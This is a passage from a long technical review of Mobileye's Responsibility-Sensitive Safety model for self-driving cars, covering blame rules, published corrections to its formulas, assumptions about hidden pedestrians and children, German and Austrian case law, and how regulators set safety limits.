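The duty begins when a situation is dangerous and the other car has failed to respond properly. The software predicts the other car's motion by assuming it will keep its present acceleration or, if it is slowing down, come to a stop. It then looks for a maneuver that avoids a collision and ends at a safe distance. The maneuver must satisfy the car's proper response to everyone else, and the car may not brake harder than the model's limit, because drivers behind rely on that limit. If such a maneuver exists, the car must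 perform it. In the example of the drifting neighbor, the car could brake or move over.

Shashua adds that a car may break traffic law to escape danger, for example by crossing a solid line, but may not choose a minor crash to prevent a serious one. Taken literally, this would forbid scraping a parked van to avoid hitting a child. Shashua argues that judgments of severity are subjective and may miss something important, such as a baby in the back seat of the other car. He writes that if society wanted to permit such trade-offs, RSS could assign responsibility for all the resulting crashes to whoever started the chain of events.

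Evasive action has no guarantee like the one for following distance. It depends on a simple forecast of what a driver who has just behaved unexpectedly will do next, and there may be no maneuver that avoids a collision.

### Who is responsible, and what happens if everyone complies

Under RSS, anyone who fails to make the proper response before a crash is responsible for it. A driver who hits another car from behind is usually at fault, but not if the front car was rolling backward down a hill. Two drivers who meet head-on and both fail to brake are both responsible.

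Under RSS, sometimes nobody is responsible for a crash. For example, three cars are in one lane, and the first is standing still. The second swerves around it at the last moment, and the third, whose driver could not see the first car, crashes into it. At 30 meters per second, even a car with excellent brakes needs 45 meters to stop, and highway drivers often keep less room than that. RSS lets the third driver assume that the second is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead, so the third driver isn't responsible. The second driver responded improperly but was not in the crash.

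Mobileye tested its definition of responsibility against 37 typical crash scenarios listed by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These scenarios represent 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles. Shashua wrote that all of them fit the model and that he knew of no case in which blame under RSS differed from common sense. In the published analysis, however, Mobileye left out scenarios that involve only one party, such as loss of control, and made its own common-sense judgments about blame in the rest.

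Another approach is to learn from data how people divide responsibility. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) defines responsibility as how much each party contributes to keeping everyone safe. Its model, trained on real driving, estimates a range of possible divisions for each scene, whereas RSS applies a fixed rule. Such a model may better predict who will give way, but the way people usually divide responsibility is not necessarily safe.

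The broadest result in RSS is that no collisions occur if all road users respond properly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "utopia" and prove it even for roads where parked cars and buildings block the view. The result does not predict how many crashes will occur if some people do not comply. Hasuo considers zero accidents unrealistic because not everyone will comply, especially while people are still driving.

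How serious this is depends on who the other road users are. Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, distinguish the theorem that nobody crashes if everyone follows the rules from the assumption that everyone does follow them. They consider the assumption realistic for driverless vehicles, because engineers can install software that enforces the rules. Pedestrians need to follow only mild rules, such as not jumping onto highways, which law and custom enforce. This is reasonable for most adults, but law and custom have little effect on how a three-year-old behaves.

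### What outside researchers found

Mobileye invites outsiders to look for situations that a car following RSS could not handle. Researchers have found gaps in the model and have also strengthened the support for parts of it.

Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, tried to state the RSS rules precisely enough for a computer to check. They noticed that RSS allows for a delay in braking but assumes each car knows the others' speeds instantly. If that information arrives late, they argue, cars that follow the rules can crash. Two cars may also disagree about when the danger began, which makes it unclear whether every crash has a responsible party. A designer could try to include the sensing delay in the response time, but Roohi and colleagues point out that any such fix needs its own proof. None of the automatic verification tools they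 reviewed could express the problem.

A year later, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) reported in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* an error in the original formula that arises when the rear car has the better brakes. The formula compares where the cars stop, so it misses collisions that happen while both are still moving. Weast worked at Intel, Mobileye's parent company, so the check was not entirely independent.

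The worked example shows how if the brakes are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 1g and the front car at 0.6g. The formula now gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car needs less road to stop. But in the worst case, the rear car accelerates for half a second while the front car is already slowing down. It then remains faster for another 1.1 seconds, gaining 3.6 meters in total on the front car. If the gap is any smaller than that, the cars collide while both are still traveling at more than 50 km/h, even though the rear car should, according to the formula, stop safely behind.

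The original proof is correct under its assumption that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. However, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also suggest a higher braking value for driverless cars because they can brake better than human drivers. A driverless car behind an old truck could easily be in the situation that the formula misses. Koopman and colleagues correct the formula by also calculating the gap needed when the two speeds are equal, and using the larger distance.

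*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) gives the most thorough check of the following distance, with machine-checked proofs in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover from the same family as the one used for the robot proofs described earlier. The proof relies on the fact that, throughout the drive, the rear car's stopping point under moderate braking is never beyond the front car's stopping point under its hardest braking. Strauss and Mitsch proved that the RSS distances prevent collisions between cars traveling in the same direction or toward each other, and that any shorter distance allows a crash. The proofs keep the assumption that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, so they don't cover the case that Koopman and colleagues found.

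Strauss and Mitsch also turned the verified rules into Python code and used the ModelPlex monitoring software to check simulated cars. In one simulation, the rear car had a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one step after it should have begun its proper response. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when a proper response would still have prevented the crash. They left sideways movement for future work. A car has to stop before it can reverse, but it can change from drifting left to drifting right without stopping, so the same proof does not apply.

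Haydon and colleagues cite a report that a simulated car behaved dangerously at an intersection under the supervision of an RSS software library. They explain that the library essentially applied the following-distance rule, which does not cover crossing traffic. Their method models each vehicle separately, then searches automatically for a condition that makes a given response safe. They tried it on a car that turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle. The resulting rule was safe in their experiments, as they had proved it would be, and was not overly cautious.

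RSS can also supervise software that nobody can verify, such as a neural network. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) extended the proofs to systems in which a simpler, verified controller takes over when necessary, and applied them to a car pulling over. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapted RSS to driving functions that a car hands over to other computers.

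### Does RSS only avoid blame?

Soon after Mobileye published RSS, critics objected that it seemed designed to protect manufacturers from liability. Shashua called this a misunderstanding. He wrote that human judgment includes "avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame", and that RSS does not let a car cause a collision even when it has the right of way. The duty to take evasive action supports him, since it requires a car to avoid hitting someone who has run a red light if it can, even though the car would not be to blame.

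Liability was nevertheless one of the reasons for the model. In Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018), Shashua says that suppliers and car manufacturers will be liable for accidents and argues that they need a model to clarify blame. Hasuo describes unclear liability as a major obstacle to automated driving, and RSS as an answer to it. Concern about liability gives companies a reason to do no more than the rules require, though it doesn't make the rules unsafe.

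The engineer Koopman argues in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that blame is a poor measure of safety. He is discussing crash statistics and does not mention RSS, but his main example applies to it. He imagines a robotaxi that brakes more suddenly than people do, so human drivers often run into it. It might have twice as many crashes as a human driver without being at fault in any, and its passengers would be just as injured as if it were at fault.

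RSS would permit much of this braking. Suppose a driverless car traveling at 25 meters per second brakes at 1g for an obstacle that isn't there. A human driver 40.5 meters behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 0.6g. That driver hits the stationary car at about 53 km/h and, under RSS, is responsible for reacting too late or following too closely.

Evasive action may not prevent this crash. Once the driver behind has failed to respond, the driverless car should stop braking if it safely can. But its software still mistakenly detects an obstacle ahead, and the proper response is to brake. RSS regulates decisions, and it has no remedy when a decision is wrong only because the car has misperceived the road.

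Defenders of RSS can reply that it is a minimum standard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intend its limits for extreme cases, and expect the rest of the driving software to keep the car comfortably away from them. A manufacturer can also program its cars to avoid sudden braking, leave extra room for tailgaters and watch for drivers who look distracted. Koopman doubts that companies will put enough effort into this if the public counts only the crashes that were their fault. He wants regulators and companies to count all crashes and record fault separately. Those figures would also show whether driverless cars were preventing crashes or only shifting the blame to human drivers.

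## What a machine may assume about pedestrians, children and people it cannot see

RSS was designed mainly around drivers, who keep to lanes and know the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend it to pedestrians by changing the numbers in the formulas and deciding who has priority on each kind of road. Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street, but cars have priority on some roads with a sidewalk, where a driver need not worry that someone on the sidewalk will suddenly run into the road.

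### Three pedestrians

The first example is a woman standing in a residential street. She could set off in any direction, so the car has to consider all of them. The model assumes that she accelerates at no more than 2 meters per second squared for half a second and then slows down at the same rate. She covers at most 25 centimeters while speeding up and another 25 while slowing down, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle with a radius of 50 centimeters around her.

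The child at the kerb stands a meter and a half from the car's path, so the same circle, with its radius of 50 centimeters, ends a meter short of the path, and the car may pass at 30 km/h. Under the passive-safety condition of Mitsch and colleagues, the car could not pass this child at any speed. The two results differ because passive safety assumes only a limit on the child's speed, whereas the 50-centimeter radius also assumes that the child notices the danger within half a second and stops. A child who sets off at the assumed acceleration and keeps going reaches the car's path in 1.2 seconds, but the car needs 1.9 seconds to stop.

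In the second example, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car has priority, so it may drive past at normal speed, assuming that the pedestrian will stay on the sidewalk. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must stop. If they step out later than that, the car is not responsible for hitting them.

The third is a runner on a residential road, moving at 10 km/h, or 2.8 meters per second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues keep the parameters of the first example and print a stopping distance of roughly 15 meters. Their own formula gives about 5:

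v·ρ + A·ρ²/2 + (v + A·ρ)²/(2b) = 1.4 + 0.25 + 3.6 ≈ 5.2 meters.

These are the rear car's terms from the following-distance formula, with v as the runner's speed. The runner would need 15 meters to stop only if they slowed down gently, at about half a meter per second squared.

This distance determines who is responsible for a collision. A car must not enter the runner's route closer than this. If it enters farther ahead and the runner fails to stop, the runner is responsible. The printed figure gives the runner more than five seconds before reaching the car, but under the recomputed one, a car is allowed to cut across 6 meters ahead of a runner who will be there in 2.2 seconds and might not have seen it.

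### People hidden from view

*Occlusion* occurs when something blocks a car's view, so a person may be present but unseen. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the *exposure time* of a person or vehicle as the first moment when nothing blocks the line between it and the car. The ordinary rules apply from then on, but the situation may have become dangerous earlier, when the car could not detect the danger.

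RSS lets a car rule out two kinds of "unreasonable situation" when it considers what might be hidden from view, so that it can still pull out at a blind junction. Under the most cautious policy, which assumes that every hidden spot contains something moving at the worst possible speed, a car could never join a main road beside a tall building, because a sufficiently fast car might always be approaching behind the building.

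One kind involves unreasonable speed. Two road users come into view of each other when the situation is already dangerous, and one of them has had an average speed above or below set limits since the danger began. The limits depend on the place, who has priority and the layout of the road. The car beside the building must edge out slowly enough to be safe from any hidden car within the limits, but it may ignore the possibility of a faster one.

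The other kind covers situations that can arise only if at least one party has failed to respond properly. This is why the third driver in the earlier three-car crash could assume the car ahead was keeping its distance from whatever was in front of it.

A car that follows RSS must respond properly to everyone it can see, and to anyone who might be hidden, except in these unreasonable situations. It must also not move at an unreasonable speed, because others may not be able to see it either.

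For people on foot, the important limit is on sideways speed. A car passing a parked bus may assume that nothing behind the bus is moving quickly into its lane, so it does not have to slow down much. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat a child behind a parked car the same way, allowing an approaching car to assume that a hidden pedestrian "will not perform a cut-in", meaning that the child will not jump out.

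Suppose a child runs into the car's path from out of view, as happened in Santa Monica in 2026. If the child comes into view a meter from the car's path, running at 3 meters per second, they are in front of the car a third of a second later, before the brakes have engaged. A car that was close enough hits the child at 30 km/h. Under the rules proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the car is not responsible because it complied with them, and if anyone is responsible, it is the child. Their discussion of occlusion begins with drivers who say they couldn't see the person they hit, and with the usual reply that they should have been more careful, but in this case the car is excused on the same grounds those drivers give.

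The model does not require such a lenient assumption. A regulator could set the limit on sideways speed at a child's running pace, at least near schools, and a car following the same definitions would then crawl. But the definitions don't help the regulator decide where to do this.

### How likely a hidden child is

Koopman and colleagues accept that a car can't crawl past every parked vehicle in case a child is behind it. They propose that a driverless car judge the risk from context, as human drivers do. The car would start with a *prior probability*, an estimate made before it has seen any child of how likely one is to run out. It would then change its speed as the estimate changed.

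In their example, the estimate is low in the middle of the night and medium when there are children nearby. It becomes high when a ball rolls into the street, since a child may well be running after it, and the car slows to a very low speed. Events elsewhere can also count, so the car might be more careful about hidden pedestrians around a stadium after a World Cup match. The car uses the estimate to select one of several sets of bounded driving conditions. Engineers prove the car safe within each set, but it remains uncertain whether the car has selected the right one.

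This approach works better for the child behind the parked car, provided that there is some cue to the child's presence, such as a ball or friends nearby. If a child runs out without such cues, the car will have estimated the risk as low. Koopman and colleagues give no probabilities and leave the mathematics of switching between conditions to later work. They suggest starting cautiously by keeping new vehicles below 20 km/h in a wide variety of circumstances and allowing higher speeds only as engineers validate them.

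Small probabilities also add up across a fleet. Suppose one parked car in a million hides a child who will run out just as a vehicle passes. A driver on a street with 50 parked cars has a one in 20,000 chance of meeting such a child, and may drive there for years without it happening. A fleet that drives down 100,000 such streets a day would meet an average of five.

### What the law lets drivers assume

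Courts have dealt with the same question for decades. Under the *principle of trust* (Vertrauensgrundsatz) in German traffic law, road users who behave properly may expect others to do the same, unless something they can see suggests otherwise. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) applied this principle to a runner in *Schadensersatz nach unfallbedingter Kollision eines Fahrzeugs mit Fußgänger* (2023).

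The man was crossing a bridge at about 11 p.m., from the driver's left, when the car hit him in its lane. An expert estimated that he was probably moving at 12 to 18 km/h. The lower court held that the driver could trust him to stop at the center line and let the car pass. The BGH disagreed. A driver does not have to expect an adult to step out just in front of the car, or to set off again after stopping in the middle of the road. But this man was running, and the lower court had not found that he showed any sign of having seen the car. The driver therefore had to allow for the possibility that he would keep going, even though the car had the right of way.

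Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) assumes that a runner will stop if there is room. By contrast, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) suggested in a 1975 ruling that drivers may rely on a pedestrian to wait in the middle of the road only if they can be sure that the pedestrian has seen them and is acting accordingly. In 2023 the court left open whether drivers always need to be sure of this.

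A machine can rely much less on a pedestrian having seen the car when that pedestrian is a small child. According to Familienportal.NRW's *Kinder im Straßenverkehr* (2022), a brochure for parents, preschool children often reason that if they can see the car, the car can see them. Such a child may look straight at the car and walk out because they think it has seen them.

German law makes an explicit exception for children, older people and people in need of help. Section 3(2a) of the road traffic regulations (StVO), published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, requires drivers to avoid any danger to them, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. The exception depends on who the person is, so a driverless car has to recognize a child as a child to apply it. Section 3 also forbids drivers to obstruct traffic by going too slowly without good reason.

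Austria's road traffic act, as reproduced by the legal database JUSLINE, lets road users trust that others will follow the traffic rules. It makes exceptions for children, people with a white cane or a yellow armband, and people with an obvious physical impairment. It also excludes anyone whose conspicuous behavior shows that they can't understand the dangers of traffic or act on that understanding. An automated car would have to identify people in this last group from their behavior alone.

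Neither list mentions people whom the driver cannot see. The closest German ruling, the BGH's *Schadensersatzanspruch einer Autofahrerin nach Verkehrsunfall im Zusammenhang mit Kollision mit Müllcontainer* (2023), concerns adults. A care worker drove past a refuse truck that was visibly at work, leaving a gap of at most about 50 centimeters. She was driving at 13 km/h where the limit was 30. A refuse collector pushed a large container out from behind the truck without looking, and she hit it.

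A lower court found no fault with a driver who had a collision while passing a refuse truck, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that she had been going too fast. Refuse collectors concentrate on their work and have to do it quickly, so a driver must expect one to come out from behind the truck and take a few careless steps into the road. A driver who cannot leave enough space at the side must go slowly enough to stop at once. An expert had found that the driver in this case could have avoided the collision at her speed if she had recognized the danger from 5 meters away, but the BGH held that she had to be able to stop for a danger that appeared closer than that. The court added that drivers need not expect every conceivable mistake.

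Other courts have usually required walking pace in this situation. At 5 km/h, a driver who takes a second to react and then brakes at 6 meters per second squared stops in about a meter and a half. A driverless car whose brakes engage after half a second could stop in the same distance from about 8 km/h. If courts applied the same standard to machines, faster reactions would let them drive only slightly faster.

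Rulings on hidden children depend on what the driver had reason to expect. Austria's supreme court, the OGH (1974), held that drivers do not generally have to expect a child to leap out of a hedge or a gateway. A 1977 decision listed with it suggests that a driver does have to expect this if he knew there were several children in a farmyard beside the road. In another ruling, the OGH (1974) held that drivers must always expect preschool children who are already on the road to behave improperly, especially if nobody is supervising them. It applied this rule again in 2021 to a collision between a small child and a cyclist.

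Like the proposal by Koopman and colleagues, these decisions oblige the driver to slow down when there is evidence of children, before any particular child appears. They may differ from the proposal on whether a driver can expect fewer children at night. *Erhöhte Sorgfaltspflicht des PKW-Fahrers gegenüber Kindern bei Gefahrenzeichen*, published by the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), summarizes a 1993 BGH ruling on the road sign that warns of children. In principle, the sign applies at all hours. Drivers who pass it must expect children to enter the road suddenly, so they must be ready to brake and, if necessary, slow down. A car that lowered its estimate of the likelihood of children after dark and sped up past such a sign might break German law.

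Even a careful driver cannot prevent every accident. DGUV also reports a case in which a father stood behind his parked car at the roadside, holding his children by their clothes. As another car drove past, one boy pulled free, ran into the road and broke his thigh. The court dismissed the claim against the driver because the accident was unavoidable.

In German law, *Halterhaftung* is the liability of a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, for the danger of operating it, whether or not the driver did anything wrong. According to *Halterhaftung bei Unfall mit dementem Fußgänger* (2021), a Bavarian ruling that later went to appeal, keepers can no longer escape this liability to a pedestrian by showing that the accident was unavoidable. A pedestrian's own carelessness can reduce the compensation, but the court held that this did not apply to a man with severe dementia because he could not be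 at fault. RSS has only one concept of responsibility, whereas German courts can clear a driver without blaming a child because they can still make the keeper pay.

### Planning for someone who may not be there

*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) builds the possibility of a hidden pedestrian into a car's decisions. It uses *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts both to reach its goals and to reduce its uncertainty. In simulation, the car approaches a 10-meter-long parked obstacle at 36 km/h. It keeps 100 guesses about what is behind the obstacle, some with a pedestrian at a particular place and others with nobody. It compares 100 possible sequences of steering and acceleration against these guesses and favors those that make progress, avoid collisions and give it a chance to find out whether someone is there.

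Two additions keep the car cautious. The first returns each imagined pedestrian to the starting point for as long as that spot remains hidden. Without this reset, each imagined pedestrian soon walks out from behind the obstacle. The car detects nobody there, so it discards the guess, treats the road as clear and speeds up. The second addition makes some of the imagined pedestrians suddenly surge forward, turn back or freeze while the car is planning.

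The simulated pedestrians behaved in five awkward ways, such as hesitating, turning back or rushing out at the last moment. Over 600 runs, the car collided 5.3% of the time. A version that reacted only to visible pedestrians collided 82.2% of the time, compared with 41.3% for one that always slowed to a fixed speed near the obstacle and 27.5% for a car trained by trial and error. The tests were harsh, with pedestrians' top speeds ranging from 14 to 29 km/h.

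The results depended heavily on how likely the car considered a pedestrian to be at the start:

| Initial belief that someone is there | Collisions, all pedestrians | Collisions, pedestrian rushes out | Average time of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100% | 6.4 s |
| 0.2 | 29.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 s |
| 0.4 | 12.0% | 10.8% | 7.8 s |
| 0.8 | 5.3% | 0% | 8.7 s |

This is a problem for any plan to use realistic probabilities. The chance that a particular parked car hides a child who is about to run out is far below 0.2, and with only 100 equally weighted guesses, a one-in-a-million possibility would normally not appear among them. The belief of 0.8 worked well partly because there was a pedestrian in every run. Chen and colleagues did not measure how much time the car would waste on streets where nobody was hiding. They suggest that software that interprets images could supply the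 initial belief, for example by raising it when a bus has stopped at a crosswalk. For an ordinary row of parked cars, designers would probably have to set it well above the true probability, based on how careful they want the car to be.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, make that choice explicit. Their designer sets a tolerated risk ε, and the car tries to keep its probability Ψ of avoiding a collision at or above 1 − ε. The researchers first estimated Ψ for many combinations of position and speed, by repeatedly simulating a car that drives normally until it sees a pedestrian and then brakes. On the road, the car looks up Ψ for its present state. If Ψ is too low, the car makes the smallest change to its planned acceleration that satisfies

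dΨ/dt ≥ −α·(Ψ − (1 − ε)),

where α was 0.2 in the experiments. If the target is 0.95 and the present value is 0.90, for example, Ψ must rise by at least 0.01 per second, so the car slows down. The researchers prove that a car which starts at or above the target and always satisfies this condition stays there, provided that the model of pedestrians is right.

In tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, a parked truck hid pedestrians who appeared at random times. When the car started 120 meters away and the target was 0.95, the method avoided a collision in 98% of 50 runs and took 23.5 seconds on average. A controller that braked whenever it detected any hidden risk was equally safe but took 31.4 seconds. A car that held its speed took 9.3 seconds but avoided a collision in 74% of runs. From another starting point, the method took 26.9 seconds, compared with 55.5 for the controller that braked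 for any risk.

A result of 98% in 50 runs means one collision, and 50 runs are too few to show that the true collision rate is below 5%. A real car that accepted a 5% risk at each hidden crossing would hit someone within days. Designers can set the accepted risk, ε, much lower, but they would then need far more simulated runs to measure such rare collisions. They would also need more realistic pedestrians, because the ones Wang and colleagues simulated all walked at a steady 1 meter per second, a third of the running child's speed.

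## Setting and testing the numbers behind the assumptions

Every guarantee described so far depends on numbers that somebody chose, such as how fast a person walks, how hard the car ahead can brake or how much risk is acceptable beside a parked truck. A proof shows that a car is safe if those limits hold, but not that they will hold on a particular road or that they are the right limits to use.

### What it costs to assume the worst

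*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) explains why the limits cannot simply be as cautious as possible. A driverless car that had to guarantee it would never hit the car ahead, anywhere and at any time, would have to assume that every vehicle can brake as hard as the best-braking vehicle on any road, perhaps a race car. It would therefore keep a very long gap.

In the earlier example of two cars at 90 km/h, the safe gap was 40.5 meters assuming a limit on how hard the front car can brake, and 72.4 meters assuming it could stop instantly. If every car is 4.5 meters long, a lane at that speed carries 2,000 cars an hour with the shorter gaps and fewer than 1,200 with the longer ones.

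A 19.3-meter gap is enough if the car ahead never brakes harder than 0.6g, and with that gap the lane could carry almost 3,800 cars an hour. But if the car ahead did brake at 1g, the rear car could obey the rule throughout and still hit it at a relative speed of nearly 50 km/h.

Weast regards the balance between safety and usefulness as partly cultural. A following distance that seems safe in Italy may not seem safe in Germany, so Weast wants each society to tune the numbers to its own expectations. This is reasonable for following distances, because drivers who share a road also share driving habits. But it is a poor way to set a bound on how fast a child might run, because children run at much the same speed in both countries.

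### From 1.4 to 727 meters

Koopman and colleagues calculated the following distance for a wide range of brakes and road surfaces. The table gives some of their results, in meters, for two cars traveling at 25 meters per second. Each entry is the distance needed in the worst case within its ranges, when the rear car brakes most weakly and the front car brakes hardest. The bottom row has no upper limit on the front car's braking, so in the worst case that car stops instantly.

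| Front car brakes at | Rear car: 0.05–0.1g | Rear car: 0.3–0.4g | Rear car: 0.6–1g | Rear car: 1g or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3g | 621.0 | 25.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5–0.6g | 674.1 | 78.8 | 19.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.7–1g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 | 16.7 |
| 1g or more | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 | 48.6 |

The required gap depends most on how well the rear car can brake. Changing only the assumption about the car ahead adds at most 106 meters, while changing only the rear car's braking, from good brakes on a dry road to the grip of an icy one, adds more than 600 meters. On ice, the rear car therefore needs most of its gap because of the road surface, whatever the driver ahead intends.

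A car's braking ability may be uncertain. Koopman and colleagues list overheated or wet brakes, cold tires, slopes and curves as reasons. On a curve, turning uses some of the tires' grip, which leaves less for braking. Even on the same snowy road, two cars may have different grip if the front car stops on a cleared track while the car behind is slightly to one side, on ice.

Designers could always be safe by using the largest gap in the table, 727 meters, but other drivers would hardly tolerate it on a warm summer day. Koopman and colleagues also reject two easier approaches. Putting probabilities through the formula would lose much of the benefit of having a proof, and choosing a "worst" case that is only usually the worst "simply buries the problem", they write.

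### Proving safety one set of conditions at a time

Their own remedy is the same one they propose for hidden children. The car switches between sets of conditions, and engineers prove it safe within each. These sets are segments of the *operational design domain*, the full range of conditions in which a driverless car is supposed to work. One segment might cover speeds of 54 to 56 miles per hour on a flat, dry, divided highway, and another all icy hills. Engineers can reproduce each segment's worst case on a test track. If conditions fall outside every segment, the car switches to a defensive mode, which usually means stopping.

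A new segment is worth adding only if it allows a much shorter gap in a common situation and the car can tell when it applies. To tell, the car might have to brake lightly now and then to measure its grip. It can also change segments in advance, for example by preparing for ice as it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. The car may consider a warning from another vehicle when choosing a segment, without having to accept the warning as true.

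This moves the uncertainty from the proof to the choice of segment. The proof for dry roads remains correct, but it does not apply if a car wrongly classifies an icy road as dry. Suppose that car keeps the 40.5-meter gap on ice that allows only 0.05g of braking, and the car ahead brakes at 1g on a cleared track. The following car can hit the stopped car at more than 85 km/h, barely slower than it was going when the emergency began.

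Koopman and colleagues accept that the uncertainty remains, but argue that it is easier to deal with in this form. One advantage is that wrongly preparing for ice is much less serious than failing to notice it. The car loses some time, so when in doubt it can choose the more cautious segment. But somebody still has to show how often the car fails to notice ice, and that requires the statistical evidence that RSS was supposed to make less important.

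### Changing the limits while driving

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, July 2026) uses a vision-language model to recognize conditions. Every two seconds, the model processes an image from the front camera and classifies the road as dry, wet or snowy. It also identifies the weather, whether it is day or night, and how much artificial light there is.

A table gives the friction coefficient μ as 0.8 for dry roads, 0.4 for wet roads and 0.2 for snow. The car's assumed maximum deceleration is μ·g, up to the mechanical limit of its brakes. At 25 meters per second, the assumed braking distance is therefore 40 meters on a dry road and 159 meters on snow. Poor visibility adds a margin to the following distance. Braking and steering also share the available grip, so the car has to slow down before a snowy curve. A separate controller drives the car within these limits, updating its commands 20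 times a second without waiting for the slower model.

Yang and colleagues tested the adaptive system in the CARLA simulator against a fixed version, whose limits stayed at the values for a dry road in clear weather. In 54 runs, a car ahead braked hard to a stop. The adaptive version completed all 54 and the fixed version completed 44. The fixed version failed in half of the snow runs, mostly by sliding out of its lane. On snow with no car ahead, the fixed version completed 6 of 18 runs, while the adaptive version completed all 18 by slowing to an average of 44 km/h. When following a car at constant speed, the adaptive version increased its average gap from 24 meters in clear daylight to 48 meters on an unlit night.

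The comparison favors adaptation because the fixed limits were wrong for snow. The researchers did not test limits fixed for snow, which might have prevented the same failures but slowed driving on dry roads.

The guarantee also depends on the model's labels. After training on images from the simulator, the model correctly identified the road surface in 99.4% of test images from the same simulator. A car that checks every two seconds makes 1,800 readings an hour, so about 11 would be wrong. Most might do no harm, since the next reading could correct them. A more serious problem is that the model has no label for ice. It would have to label an icy road as dry, wet or snowy, and even the grip value for snow is at least twice that of the iciest roads in the braking table.

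Other systems adjust what the car assumes about people. *SafeCast* (2025) infers the acceleration and braking limits in RSS from the recorded motion of nearby road users, and uses them to forecast where those road users will go. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) learns the range of another driver's maneuvers during the encounter and uses it to calculate the driver's *reachable set*, meaning every position the driver could reach within a given time. It then keeps the car out of that set. In physical experiments, the car adjusted its margin as the other driver's behavior changed, and avoided a vehicle that suddenly moved into its lane while it was overtaking.

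Learning someone's limits from their recent behavior works only if they keep behaving similarly. A road that looks snowy is probably slippery, but a driver who has been gentle for a minute may still brake as hard as the car allows. A child who has stood at the kerb for ten seconds has barely moved, and a system that took this as the child's limit would speed up at the wrong moment. Systems that learn limits this way need a minimum for how much movement they assume is possible, and calm behavior must not lower it.

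*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) describes a method for adjusting a car's safety limits in response to its user's remarks, such as "That was too fast, please slow down." Requests for more caution are easy to grant, but a request to hurry would put some of the extra risk on pedestrians, who have no way to object.

### Who sets the limits

A manufacturer that chose all of its own bounds could prove almost any style of driving safe. Standards bodies, regulators and legislators have begun to restrict that choice, though few of their rules contain numbers.

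The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, issued IEEE 2846-2022 in April 2022. The standard defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider when they build safety models such as RSS (IEEE, 2022). It specifies which kinds of behavior to bound, but developers have to find the values themselves. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, recommends ways to choose values for a given situation, update them as the situation develops and check the results (IEEE, 2024). The 2022 standard was still active in 2026, and IEEE (2026) lists an amendment, 2846a, published in May. The working group planned to consider proposals for new projects at a workshop in July.

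*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) uses recordings of real traffic in four scenarios to derive limits on road users' motion that match a measurable rate of occurrence. Such a limit comes with a known chance that someone will exceed it, and stating that chance is more accurate than calling the limit a worst case. However, the recordings must include enough of the people the limit is supposed to cover. A limit derived from thousands of adults and a few small children may be a poor guide to how the children move. The paper leaves hidden road users to later work.

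UN Regulation 157 instead requires the machine to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a highway at up to 130 km/h. The regulation includes two computer models of such a driver to help decide which crashes the driver would prevent. In 2025, any car in Europe with such a system had to conform to the regulation before the system could be used on highways.

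By 2026 the UN also had rules for automated driving systems in general. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations, lists them as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. It also lists a request to let the responsible working group draft amendments to both.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar phrase. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts already judge careless driving against a competent and careful driver, but they apply that standard to one driver's conduct after the event. An engineer needs to know beforehand how many meters such a driver would leave beside a parked van, and the Act gives no figure. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second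 half of 2027, after pilot services from spring 2026.

*Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing simulation tests focus on avoiding collisions and do not match what regulators will ask for. It proposes a single framework for judging how well a car drives, both in test scenarios and after it enters service.

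### Are the benchmark drivers competent and careful?

The two drivers in Regulation 157 are sets of formulas that can be checked against how people drive. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) did this for cut-ins, in which a slower vehicle moves abruptly into the lane just ahead.

One model, called the threshold model here, reacts when the other vehicle has moved more than 37.5 centimeters from the center of its own lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 to begin braking. It brakes only if the cars would collide in less than two seconds at their present speeds, and it brakes hard, at 7.6 meters per second squared. The other, the fuzzy safety model, predicts whether the vehicles' paths will meet and brakes in proportion to the danger. It decelerates at up to 4 meters per second squared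 as a precaution and at up to 6 when a crash is imminent.

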